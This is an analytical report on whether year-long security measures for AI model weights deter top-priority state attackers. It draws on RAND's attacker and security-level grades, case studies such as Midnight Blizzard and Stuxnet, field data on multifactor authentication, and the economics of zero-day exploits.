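# Whether quick measures to protect AI model weights matter against top-tier state attackers

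## Who the attackers are and what can be done within a year

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, stored as files that run to terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without its developer. AI companies guard them against criminals, their own employees and foreign intelligence services. A developer can have quick measures working within about 12 months, while long-lead measures take years because they depend on new buildings, new hardware or an isolated network. Security specialists disagree about whether quick measures help against the strongest state attackers or only stop weaker ones. A related worry is that a company that has partly hardened its systems may act as if it were safe from an attacker its defences do not stop.

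Most of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The report focuses on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive parts of training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and the report estimates that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

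A developer cannot recall or disable stolen model weights the way it can cancel a stolen password or fix a flaw in its software. Whoever holds the copy can duplicate it offline as often as they like, without the monitoring and usage limits that the developer applies to customers on its own servers. Any measure meant to prevent the loss therefore has to work before the copying finishes. Less closely guarded models have already leaked. RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press coverage of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

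Weights are easier to defend in one respect, because they are a single large object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model is harder to protect because it spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Terabytes are also harder to steal unnoticed than a short document. But a commercial model has to be online to serve its customers, which limits how far its owner can isolate it.

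### Five grades of attacker, five grades of defence

RAND's scale of attackers runs from OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. It grades operations, not organisations or countries, so the same intelligence service can turn up at more than one grade depending on how badly it wants something. Nevo and colleagues describe each grade by the largest effort that falls within it:

| Grade | Kind of operation | People and time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
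|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but real access |
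| OC4 | Routine state operation | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The grades are points on a continuum, and attackers at each grade can do everything that those at lower grades can. Headcount and budget both rise tenfold from OC3 to OC4, but from OC4 to OC5 headcount rises tenfold and budget rises a hundredfold.

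The two state grades also differ in frequency. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. An AI company attacked by a state could therefore be one of a hundred or more targets that year, or one of that government's few highest priorities. Only in the second case is the state a top-tier attacker in the sense used here.

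RAND paired each grade with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, one at SL2 most professional opportunists, one at SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 most routine state operations. RAND defines an SL5 system more tentatively, as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that a system at that level would roughly need. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The higher levels need more layers because of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed. A state with a stock of fifty zero-days can use several on the same target and get through more layers than an attacker with one or two, who may be stopped after the first.

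### Eight measures for the first year

RAND (2024) picked out eight measures as urgent. It judged most of them feasible "within about a year" for a company that gives them priority, and wrote that frontier AI companies had not yet fully put them in place:

1. Write a security plan around theft of the weights, so that the company defends the routes a thief would actually take.
2. Move every copy of the weights onto a small number of monitored, access-controlled systems, which leaves fewer places to break into and makes most of the other controls possible.
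3. Cut the number of people with authorised access, and with it the number of employees who could steal the weights or whose accounts an outsider could hijack.
4. Harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model, so that they can work with the weights without being able to copy them out.
5. Run an insider-threat programme, which looks for employees who may be stealing or under pressure to steal.
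6. Build defence in depth, several layers of controls, so that one failure does not expose the weights.
7. Hire outside red teams, specialists who attack the company's systems with its consent and imitate the attackers it is worried about.
8. Adopt confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs and decrypts them only inside a protected area, out of reach of someone who controls the rest of the machine.

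The last of these is the hardest, as RAND said at the time. The technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024, though the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step. Gaps remained two years later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a trusted area in the separate host processor, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks.

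Most of the listed measures belong to the SL3 benchmark, which includes restricting access, hardening interfaces, watching for insiders, layering defences and hiring elite red teams. Centralising the weights starts at SL2, and confidential computing at SL4. SL3 measures also close some routes to states, because RAND placed each measure at the lowest level whose matching attacker can use the route it closes. A route that a crime syndicate or an insider could use is also available to an OC5 operation, since the attacker grades are cumulative. The routes that only a state can use stay open, and a top-tier state attacker needs just one of them.

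RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns the SL3 benchmark into something closer to a work plan. It contains 262 controls adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack methods that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed the controls so that a company can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. The controls are intended to protect against organised cybercrime and insiders, and defence against states is outside the paper's stated purpose.

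The estimate is still about a year, but it has become more specific. It applied to eight headings in 2024 and to 262 controls in 2026. It is still a designer's estimate of how long the work should take, which is weaker evidence than an example of a company that has done it.

### What takes years

RAND gave a much longer timetable for defending against the strongest attackers. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from them, and that developing and installing the missing defences "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". Five years was only an example, but people have since quoted it with more confidence than the wording supports. RAND was also unsure whether the work would happen unless somebody pushed for it. Its examples of the missing defences were physical limits on the data that can pass between the machines holding the weights and the outside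 world, hardware that answers queries to a model without ever releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

The fullest attempt at a plan for this is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose working groups include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft assumes RAND's OC5 attacker, with the same 1,000 people and $1 billion. It covers only requirements with long lead times, on the grounds that no company can retrofit them at short notice once the need becomes urgent. It aims for AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The target date has not moved much, since five years from RAND's report is 2029.

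The design centres on a network with no connection to any outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical cap on outbound data is meant to stop the weights leaving even if every other defence fails. Data too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, and the drafters concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites. The rooms follow part of the American standard for facilities that hold sensitive intelligence, with shielding against electromagnetic leaks. Staff fall into five tiers of vetting, and even those in the top tier must be in pairs when in the secure rooms.

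This takes years because chip makers need that long to develop new security features, and a customer who misses the design phase cannot influence the chip afterwards. The drafters also do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two such sites against a state.

One part of SL5 may be possible sooner than the five-year estimate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) contains a design for data centres that run trained models (inference) but don't train them. RAND says such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies", but they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends that interested parties start on detailed design and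 prototypes, so "today" should be read as referring to the components, not a complete data centre.

That is compatible with the gloomier view in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The condition of full use matters, because a developer that would accept a slow, sealed-off model could have SL5 protection sooner than one that wants to train new models and serve millions of customers. To protect systems in full use, Nevo proposes a government-led effort over two to three years and estimates that the large facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

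### What the experts disagreed about

The split between one year and five is controversial because people disagree about what SL3 does to an OC5 attacker. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion): six government security personnel, six people from the information-security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists.

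The experts first scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of attack was for each grade of attacker. RAND showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where they debated the scores in person. Most commented on only a minority of the methods. The final scores represent the rough centre of opinion, not a mathematical average, and RAND set aside any claim that documented attacks clearly contradicted. It developed the security levels through further rounds of consultation and sought compromises where the experts disagreed.

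The experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but their views on OC4 and OC5 varied widely. They also largely agreed on the SL1 and SL2 defences and differed over details of SL3. RAND describes the disagreements on SL4 and SL5 as deeper and more conceptual. Some experts held that the SL3 benchmark was enough to secure a system against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

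If the first position is right, a company could secure its weights in about a year, and air-gapped networks and shielded rooms are a waste of money. The second position applies as much to SL5 as to quick measures, though it is often used to argue only against the latter. Someone who holds it has no reason to prefer a five-year programme to a one-year programme, at least against OC5. The view that quick measures are useless but long-lead measures are worth the wait lies between the two, and it needs a separate argument that the defences that matter against OC5 are the slow ones.

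RAND does not report how many interviewees held the view at each end of the range, so each could be the view of one person or of a sizeable group. The feasibility scores can't be used to tell which view is right either. Each score estimates the chance that a single operation using a given method succeeds against an average technology company at SL1. Where a method targets a particular defence, RAND assumed that the company had it. The scores do not measure how much an OC5 operation's chance of success drops when the target moves from SL1 to SL3, which is the point in dispute.

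Secrecy probably explains much of the scatter. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Experts without access to secret information have to reason from attacks that were caught and made public, which may not be the best ones. RAND's experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a security level than on which matter most. They disagreed about the value of two measures that are quick or have quick versions. Some insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable, and they argued heatedly about limits on outbound data.

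### Four things "matter" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "matter". In RAND's interviews, the optimists discussed whether a system is secure, while the pessimists discussed whether it is a hurdle, and a system can be a hurdle without being secure. A quick measure could matter against a top-tier state attacker in at least four ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

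The most demanding goal is prevention, where the state tries to take the weights and fails. RAND's security levels measure only this. But prevention can be partial. Suppose an OC5 operation would succeed nine times in ten against a lightly defended company and seven times in ten against a hardened one (the numbers are invented). The second company would still not be secure, but the hardening would prevent the theft in a fifth of all attempts.

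Even when a measure doesn't prevent a theft, it can also make the attacker use more money, people or zero-days, or divert attention from other targets. The extra money alone may matter little to OC5 attackers, who have budgets of up to $1 billion. But states can run only a few top-priority operations, so if a company can withstand a routine one, the state has to either give up or use one of those few on the weights.

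Exposure means that the developer or its government discovers the theft. If they discover it while the thief is still copying the weights, they can cut the connection before the copy is complete. If they discover it afterwards, they cannot recover the copy, but the government knows that a rival has the model and can plan for it.

Delay is the last of the four tests, and people often confuse it with cost. A state can sometimes overcome a higher cost by adding people, but a cap on how much data leaves a system per day slows the copying regardless of how many people the state assigns. The value of the delay depends on how quickly the stolen model goes out of date and on whether the defender uses the time to finish the measures that take longer. An intruder might copy the weights through a capped connection over several months, be discovered a few weeks later, and end up with a model that its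 developer has already replaced. The defences would have failed completely at prevention in that case, but they might have helped considerably on the other three tests.

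## Which routes to the weights quick measures close

Whether quick measures can prevent a theft depends on how many routes lead to the weights and how many of them a developer can close within a year. An attacker blocked on one route can try another, and a top-tier state has more routes to choose from than any other attacker.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that would bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. RAND included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that are not public. Feasibility scores run from 1 to 5, where 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%.

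| Category | Vectors | Examples | Scores for a crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Scores for a top-tier state (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Unpatched software, zero-days | 2 to 4 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Phishing, password guessing | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Broken encryption, hidden backdoors | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
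| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Forgotten copies, old login pages | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation | 1 to 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, leaked radio signals | 1 to 2 | 3 to 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted USB devices, break-ins | 1 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampered hardware or code | 2 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
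| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, placed staff | 1 to 4 | 5 |

Only two of the 38 attack vectors give a crime syndicate or insider a better than 80% chance of success: social engineering (tricking employees) and expanding access they already have. Nine vectors give a routine state operation that chance, and 20 give it to a top-tier operation.

RAND picks out eight vectors that are probably out of reach for everyone below the two state grades:

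- Backdoors, or flaws that someone has deliberately built into the algorithms or products that control access.
- Model extraction, which works out the weights from the model's answers to a great many queries.
- Side-channel attacks, which pick up what a machine gives away through radio emissions, sound or power use.
- Evasion of physical access controls, for example by hacking the cameras and electronic locks.
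- Penetration of secure hardware, with tools such as lasers, acid or extreme cold.
- An armed break-in.
- Candidate placement, in which the state gets its own person hired.
- Organisational leverage, or pressure on the company as a whole.

Nine rows of the score table fit the rule for this list, or eight without military takeover, which is out of reach even for a routine state operation.

But these eight are a poor guide to what a top-tier state would do. Only three of them (evading physical controls, placing a candidate and organisational leverage) score a 5 at OC5, and backdoors score just 2. A better guide is the set of vectors where the top-tier state has a better than 80% chance of success and the crime syndicate has at most 40%. There are six: the same three, plus large numbers of zero-days, eavesdropping, and access that the organisation itself approves. Three of the six involve people,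 and only one relies on software flaws.

A "success" in these scores can be just one step towards the weights. For example, an attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a useful password has succeeded at social engineering, even if several more barriers remain.

### What a year's work does to them

Because RAND scored the vectors only for a company at SL1, matching quick measures to routes is a matter of judgement. The benchmarks for SL2 and SL3 suggest roughly this:

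| Route | Quick measure | Effect on a top-tier state |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in software that the company has not updated | Very frequent updates, with checks that they happen | Closes most of it |
| Phished, guessed or exposed passwords | Security keys | Closes most of it |
| Extra copies of the weights | Central storage and monitoring of copies | Closes it if the company finds every copy |
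| Old or weaker ways of logging in | One set of login rules, red teams | Narrows it |
| Widening a first foothold | Fewer authorised people, hardened interfaces, approval by more than one person | Narrows it |
| One or two zero-days | Two independent layers of security | Narrows it |
| Bribed or blackmailed employees | Insider-threat programme, fewer people with access | Narrows it |
| Tampered hardware and software from suppliers | Software inventory, reviews of suppliers | Narrows it a little |
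| Physical access | Guards, sweeps for intruders and devices | Stops simple entry, leaves skilled entry open |
| Zero-days in quantity | The same two layers | Leaves it open |
| Placed staff and organisational leverage | Little beyond the insider-threat programme | Leaves them open |

The quick measures work best against stolen passwords. Ordinary multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, often a code from a phone. A fake login page can collect the code too and pass it to the real site within seconds, and RAND cites a criminal service that sells this kind of phishing for $400 a month. A security key is a small device that works only with the genuine site, so a fake page gets nothing it can use. Security keys are in the SL2 benchmark, so they are among the cheaper items on the list.

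Extra copies should be just as easy to deal with, provided the company knows where they are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though this is likely to become less common. Training also produces copies, because companies save checkpoints, snapshots of a half-trained model, so that they can restart a run after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards do not cover access to checkpoint systems well enough. A company could therefore pass an ordinary security audit and still have this route open.

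Prompt updating doesn't protect against zero-days, which have no update yet, and states can get them in quantity from sources that nobody else has. Chinese law requires people who find a zero-day to report it to the government before they tell the company whose product is affected, so RAND expects the Chinese government to know about most zero-days reported from China before anyone fixes them. Zero-days can also stay usable for years, since an earlier RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding the same one.

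A company has even less control over its suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update of widely used network software and reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the American government's cybersecurity agency. An AI company can review its suppliers within a year, but it can't make them secure. It has little bargaining power over the few firms that sell AI hardware, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes.

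Giving fewer people access helps against bribery but does less against an employee placed by a state, who may be one of those with access. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors. Guards and sweeps protect a building, but states also copy laptops at airports and in hotel rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include buildings, staff vetting and supply chain checks among the things a company should start planning years before it needs them. These protect much the same routes that the quick measures leave open. *Threat Model*, a chapter of the draft SL5 standard, lists insiders, the supply chain and physical intrusion among the main routes for a top-tier attacker.

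The evidence is weaker for the routes that quick measures leave open than for those they close. RAND's experts disagreed fairly little about conventional hacking, where quick measures help most. Their opinions varied much more on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and zero-days in quantity and side channels were among the most disputed vectors. The claim that a top-tier state has plenty of other ways in therefore rests largely on the scores that the experts disagreed about most.

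### Why one open route can be enough

RAND treats conceptually distinct vectors as often being "independent paths" to the weights, and warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. A company can patch every server and still lose its weights through a forgotten backup. This is the best argument against quick measures. The chance of a theft can be written as:

P(theft) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

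Here p_i is the chance that route i works, so (1 − p_i) is the chance that it fails. The symbol Π means that these terms are multiplied together for all the routes, which gives the chance that they all fail. The formula assumes that the routes are independent and that the attacker is willing to try every one.

Suppose a mid-tier attacker has three usable routes and a top-tier attacker has six. Quick measures reduce all three of the first attacker's routes, but only the first three of the second attacker's. The numbers are invented for illustration:

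| Attacker | Chances before | Chances after | P(theft) before | P(theft) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-tier | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 61% | 14% |
| Top-tier | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 96% | 85% |

The mid-tier attacker's chance of failing on all three routes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 39%, before the measures and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%, after them. For the top-tier attacker, that chance rises from 4% to 15%. The same year of work therefore lowers the mid-tier attacker's chance of success by 47 percentage points and the top-tier attacker's by 11.

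Doing the quick measures better would not much reduce the top-tier attacker's chance of stealing the weights. Even if they closed the first three routes completely, the attacker would still have a 71% chance through the other three.

In the same example, the long-lead measures also achieve little on their own. Suppose the company skips the quick measures and spends several years cutting the attacker's chance of success on each of the last three routes to 0.05. The top-tier attacker still succeeds 87% of the time, because the routes that quick measures address are as open as before. For instance, shielding a building does not stop an attacker from phishing engineers into handing over the weights. With both sets of measures in place, the figure falls to 56%. Each set therefore makes the other more valuable, which counts against the view that quick measures are useless against a top-tier state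 but long-lead measures are worth waiting for.

The result also depends on whether the attacker tries every route. A state afraid of being noticed might try only its most promising one. Quick measures would then lower the top-tier attacker's chance of success from 50% to 40%, and the mid-tier attacker's from 30% to 5%. The gap between the two attackers remains, though 50% and 40% are far below 96% and 85%.

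Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because different routes often share later steps. Phishing, a bribe and a tampered software package may all end with somebody trying to copy terabytes out of the same few servers. If that last step succeeds half the time on every route, the 85% in the example falls to 42%. A measure at a shared step reduces every route that passes through it, including routes the company has never thought of. Hardened interfaces and limits on outbound data work this way, while a security key protects only the login. Some routes avoid the shared step, though. For example, a thief can carry out a backup drive without using the network.

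For the same reason, the feasibility scores shouldn't go straight into the formula. They count partial steps as successes, but an attacker has to complete every step of at least one route to steal the weights. Used directly, twenty scores of 80% or more would make theft by a top-tier state look practically certain.

### Whether the strongest services need the hard routes

Intelligence services often get in by easy methods, even though they may be able to use rare and difficult ones. The routes that quick measures close could therefore be the ones that states actually use, even if states could use others.

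For example, in late November 2023, a Russian state group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard started a password spray against the company, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The group got into an old test account, as Microsoft (2024) disclosed that January. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), the account did not have multifactor authentication. The group limited its attempts and used residential internet connections to avoid detection, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

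The intruders then got from the test account to corporate email through an old application that had permission to act on other accounts, according to Valence's *The Latest Microsoft Midnight Blizzard Breach is a Wakeup Call* (2024). They read the mail of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, and took some emails and documents. The investigation indicated that they were at first looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January.

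Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked how a test account could have access to executives' email at all, and why it lacked two-factor authentication. Microsoft should have been well prepared for password spraying, since it had warned in 2021 that the same group was using it (ITPro, *Sneak-and-peek Midnight Blizzard attack highlights “worrying flaws” in Microsoft security processes*). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in IT Brew's *Microsoft’s latest compromise may have been easily avoidable* (2024) that two-factor authentication could have prevented the attack, and that Microsoft was not enforcing its own policies on some systems. A company can adopt a quick measure as official policy and still lose data through a single account where the measure is not applied.

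Multifactor authentication on the test account would probably have stopped this entry, but it is much less clear that it would have stopped the operation, because Midnight Blizzard could have looked for another way in and had shown it could find one. TechTarget's *Microsoft*, an article on the breach, identifies it as the group behind the SolarWinds attack, so it had already used a far more difficult route. According to RAND, the SolarWinds intruders had also got past some forms of multifactor authentication and forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud.

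In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to try to get further in, had reached some source code and internal systems, and had increased its password spraying as much as tenfold from January to February. This supports both sides. Discovery did not make the group give up, but the group also kept guessing passwords against a company that was by then on high alert, which suggests that even an experienced service prefers an easy method while it might still work.

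Operation Aurora, the attack on Google in 2009, combined a method that takes few resources with one that takes many. In *A new approach to China* (January 2010), Google said it had detected a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" from China in mid-December, and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google believed that a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers seemed to have got into only two accounts, where they saw details such as subject lines but not the content of the emails.

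RAND classes Aurora as a targeted phishing campaign. Phishing was the lure, but Microsoft confirmed in January 2010 that the attacks also used a flaw in Internet Explorer that had no fix yet. Attackers could take over an employee's computer when the employee opened a web page, so limiting what an intruder could reach from that computer might have helped where better passwords would not.

While investigating, Google also found that third parties had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other activists. They had got in without breaching Google, most likely by phishing the users or putting malicious software on their computers. Google did not say that the same people were responsible, but the finding shows how someone could get the same kind of information without breaking into the company.

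Unlike those two cases, Stuxnet shows what happens when the easy routes are closed and the state badly wants to get in. The operation, the best-known of its kind, sabotaged the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no connection to the internet. The attackers used at least four zero-days, and press reports that RAND cites describe attacks on five suppliers and several front companies, all to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant. The obstacles made the operation much more elaborate but did not prevent it.

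The simplest reading of these cases is that an intelligence service uses the easiest route that works. The password spray exposed a weak point in Microsoft's defences, but it is very little evidence of the limits of Russian intelligence. Microsoft does not say how highly Moscow ranked the operation, but a search for what one company knew about one hacking group looks more like a routine operation than a top priority. Closing the easy route might be enough to send a group on a routine operation elsewhere. A state that had made the weights a top priority would more likely do what the Stuxnet attackers did.

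### What field studies measured

The formula needs an estimate of how much a quick measure reduces an attacker's chance of success on the route it protects. The data for logins is unusually good.

Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google asks for further proof of identity when a login looks suspicious, and the researchers compared how often 14 kinds of check stopped the attempt. Checks that rely on a device the user owns stopped all automated attempts and over 94% of phishing attempts. Questions that rely on the user's knowledge did much worse, and some stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts.

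According to Google's summary of the research, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% and 90%, respectively. No user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) manually reviewed business accounts on Microsoft's cloud that had shown suspicious activity, to see which ones intruders had taken over. By comparing accounts with and without multifactor authentication, they estimated that it reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. The study was not a randomised trial, and companies that turn the feature on are probably more careful in other ways, which may explain some of the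 benefit.

Neither study provides much evidence about top-tier states. The attempts in both were probably mostly bulk crime, and the targeted attackers that Google described were hackers for hire who charged about $750 for an account, which is below the $1,000 budget at the top of OC1. In the Google data, text messages and phone prompts both became less effective as the attackers became more selective. Persistence also improves an attacker's odds. If ten employees each have an independent 10% chance of falling for a targeted attack, the attacker has a 65% chance of catching at least one.

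Security keys are the exception because a fake page gets nothing usable from the key, however convincing the page is. A thousand skilled people should therefore not be much better at this kind of phishing than one. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since it made the keys compulsory in early 2017. State groups regularly target Google, so this is better evidence than the customer data, though the company could only count the cases it knew about.

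A state can still bypass the login. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, which RAND lists among its supply chain cases, the intruders obtained a cryptographic key and used it to make their own login tokens, which let them read the email of dozens of organisations. A security key would not have protected those accounts, because the intruders never had to log in as the users.

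## Whether added cost deters a state

Money alone matters little to a top-tier state, so a quick measure that can't stop such a state will deter it, if at all, only by making it use up something scarcer. People often defend these measures by saying that they add to the attacker's costs until the theft is no longer worth the money. That reasoning holds for a crime syndicate, which has a limited budget and plenty of easier victims.

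### The price of one more operation

According to RAND, a state with its own infrastructure pays far less for a single attack than a common way of judging security suggests. That method adds up what it would cost to break into a system, which might include $500,000 to buy or develop a serious exploit for the Chrome browser (code that takes advantage of a flaw). But such a state routinely develops and maintains these tools and can use them many times, so its next operation costs only staff time, running costs and anything it has to build specially.

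The programmes behind these tools are large, and states fund them whether or not they use the tools against an AI company. According to press reports that RAND cites, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020.

A state that weighs up a theft in this way goes ahead when:

p × V > c + d × (Z + D) + T

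Here p is the chance that the operation succeeds and V is what the weights are worth to the state. On the right, c is the direct spending on the operation and d is the chance that someone discovers it. Z is the value of the tools the state then loses, D is the diplomatic damage, and T is the value of the other work the same people could have done. The original cost of the tools is left out because the state has already paid it. A defender can still lower p or raise the terms on the right.

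Some quick measures also make an attacker's existing tools less useful. RAND distinguishes flaws in widely used software, which are hard to find but work against many targets, from flaws in one target's particular systems. Its SL3 benchmark requires that any code with access to the weights allow only simple operations and rely on as little outside code as possible. Known flaws in common products then help less with the last few steps, and the attacker has to study the company's own code. The whole cost of that work falls on one operation. RAND says that top-priority operations have dedicated teams who tailor their research to each target, so a top-tier state can afford this work for a top priority but may not be able to for a routine operation.

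RAND's feasibility scores partly account for cost, because they estimate the chance that an attacker is both able and willing to use a method, given the expense and the risk. Since 20 methods get the top score for a top-tier state, RAND's experts evidently did not expect cost to deter such a state from using them. But they were scoring attacks on a company at SL1, which has done little to raise an attacker's costs.

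### What a state loses when it uses a zero-day

If a defender catches an attacker using a zero-day, the vendor can fix the flaw, and the attacker may lose the ability to use it against every other target too. RAND considers this a real drawback of using a zero-day. How much the attacker loses depends on how long the zero-day would otherwise have lasted and how hard it is to replace.

The best historical measure comes from another RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). They obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the developers first found the flaw, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. They found no feature of a flaw that reliably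 predicted a long or short life.

Replacing an exploit was fairly quick. Once the developers had found a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, and 71% of the exploits took a month or less. The 22 days don't include the time it takes to find the flaw.

Others in the business think zero-days last for a much shorter time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown, of the company Exodus, put the average shelf life at about a year and the maximum at three. Ablon and Bogart's own data partly support him, since exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The table shows roughly what each estimate would mean for a state that wants to keep fifty working exploits in stock:

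| Estimate | Average life | Replacements needed per year | Time to write them, at 22 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, all exploits | 6.9 years | 7 | 160 days |
| Ablon and Bogart, bought from outsiders | 1.4 years | 36 | 790 days |
| Brown, in Motherboard | 1 year | 50 | 1,100 days |

Even on Brown's figure, three developers could write the replacements, though finding fifty new flaws a year would take more people. A stock of zero-days is cheap to maintain if they last a long time, though losing one then matters more. If they last about a year, maintaining the stock is expensive, but the state loses little by using one that would soon have stopped working.

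Researchers also disagree about how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. The figure depends on the period measured, falling below 1% over 90 days and rising to 40% over 14 years. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, on Schneier on Security, reports a rival estimate that at least two parties independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. A state with fifty zero-days would therefore lose about three a year on the lower estimate and eight to ten on the higher.

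These losses come from flaws that other people happen to find. A state can also lose a zero-day by using it, and that risk depends on how often defenders catch one in use. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google attributed 42 of the 90. It linked 15 of them to state espionage groups and 18 to commercial spyware vendors, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. If the unattributed cases had the same mix, defenders caught about 32 zero-days used by state espionage groups from all countries that year.

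That number is small compared with the more than 100 routine operations a year that RAND thinks each top cyber power can run. Either most operations don't use zero-days or defenders rarely notice them, and either way the expected loss is lower. Suppose an operation uses five exploits worth $500,000 each and has a one in five chance of losing them all (again, invented numbers). The expected loss is $500,000, which is a twentieth of a $10 million budget for a routine operation and a negligible share of the budget for a top-priority one.

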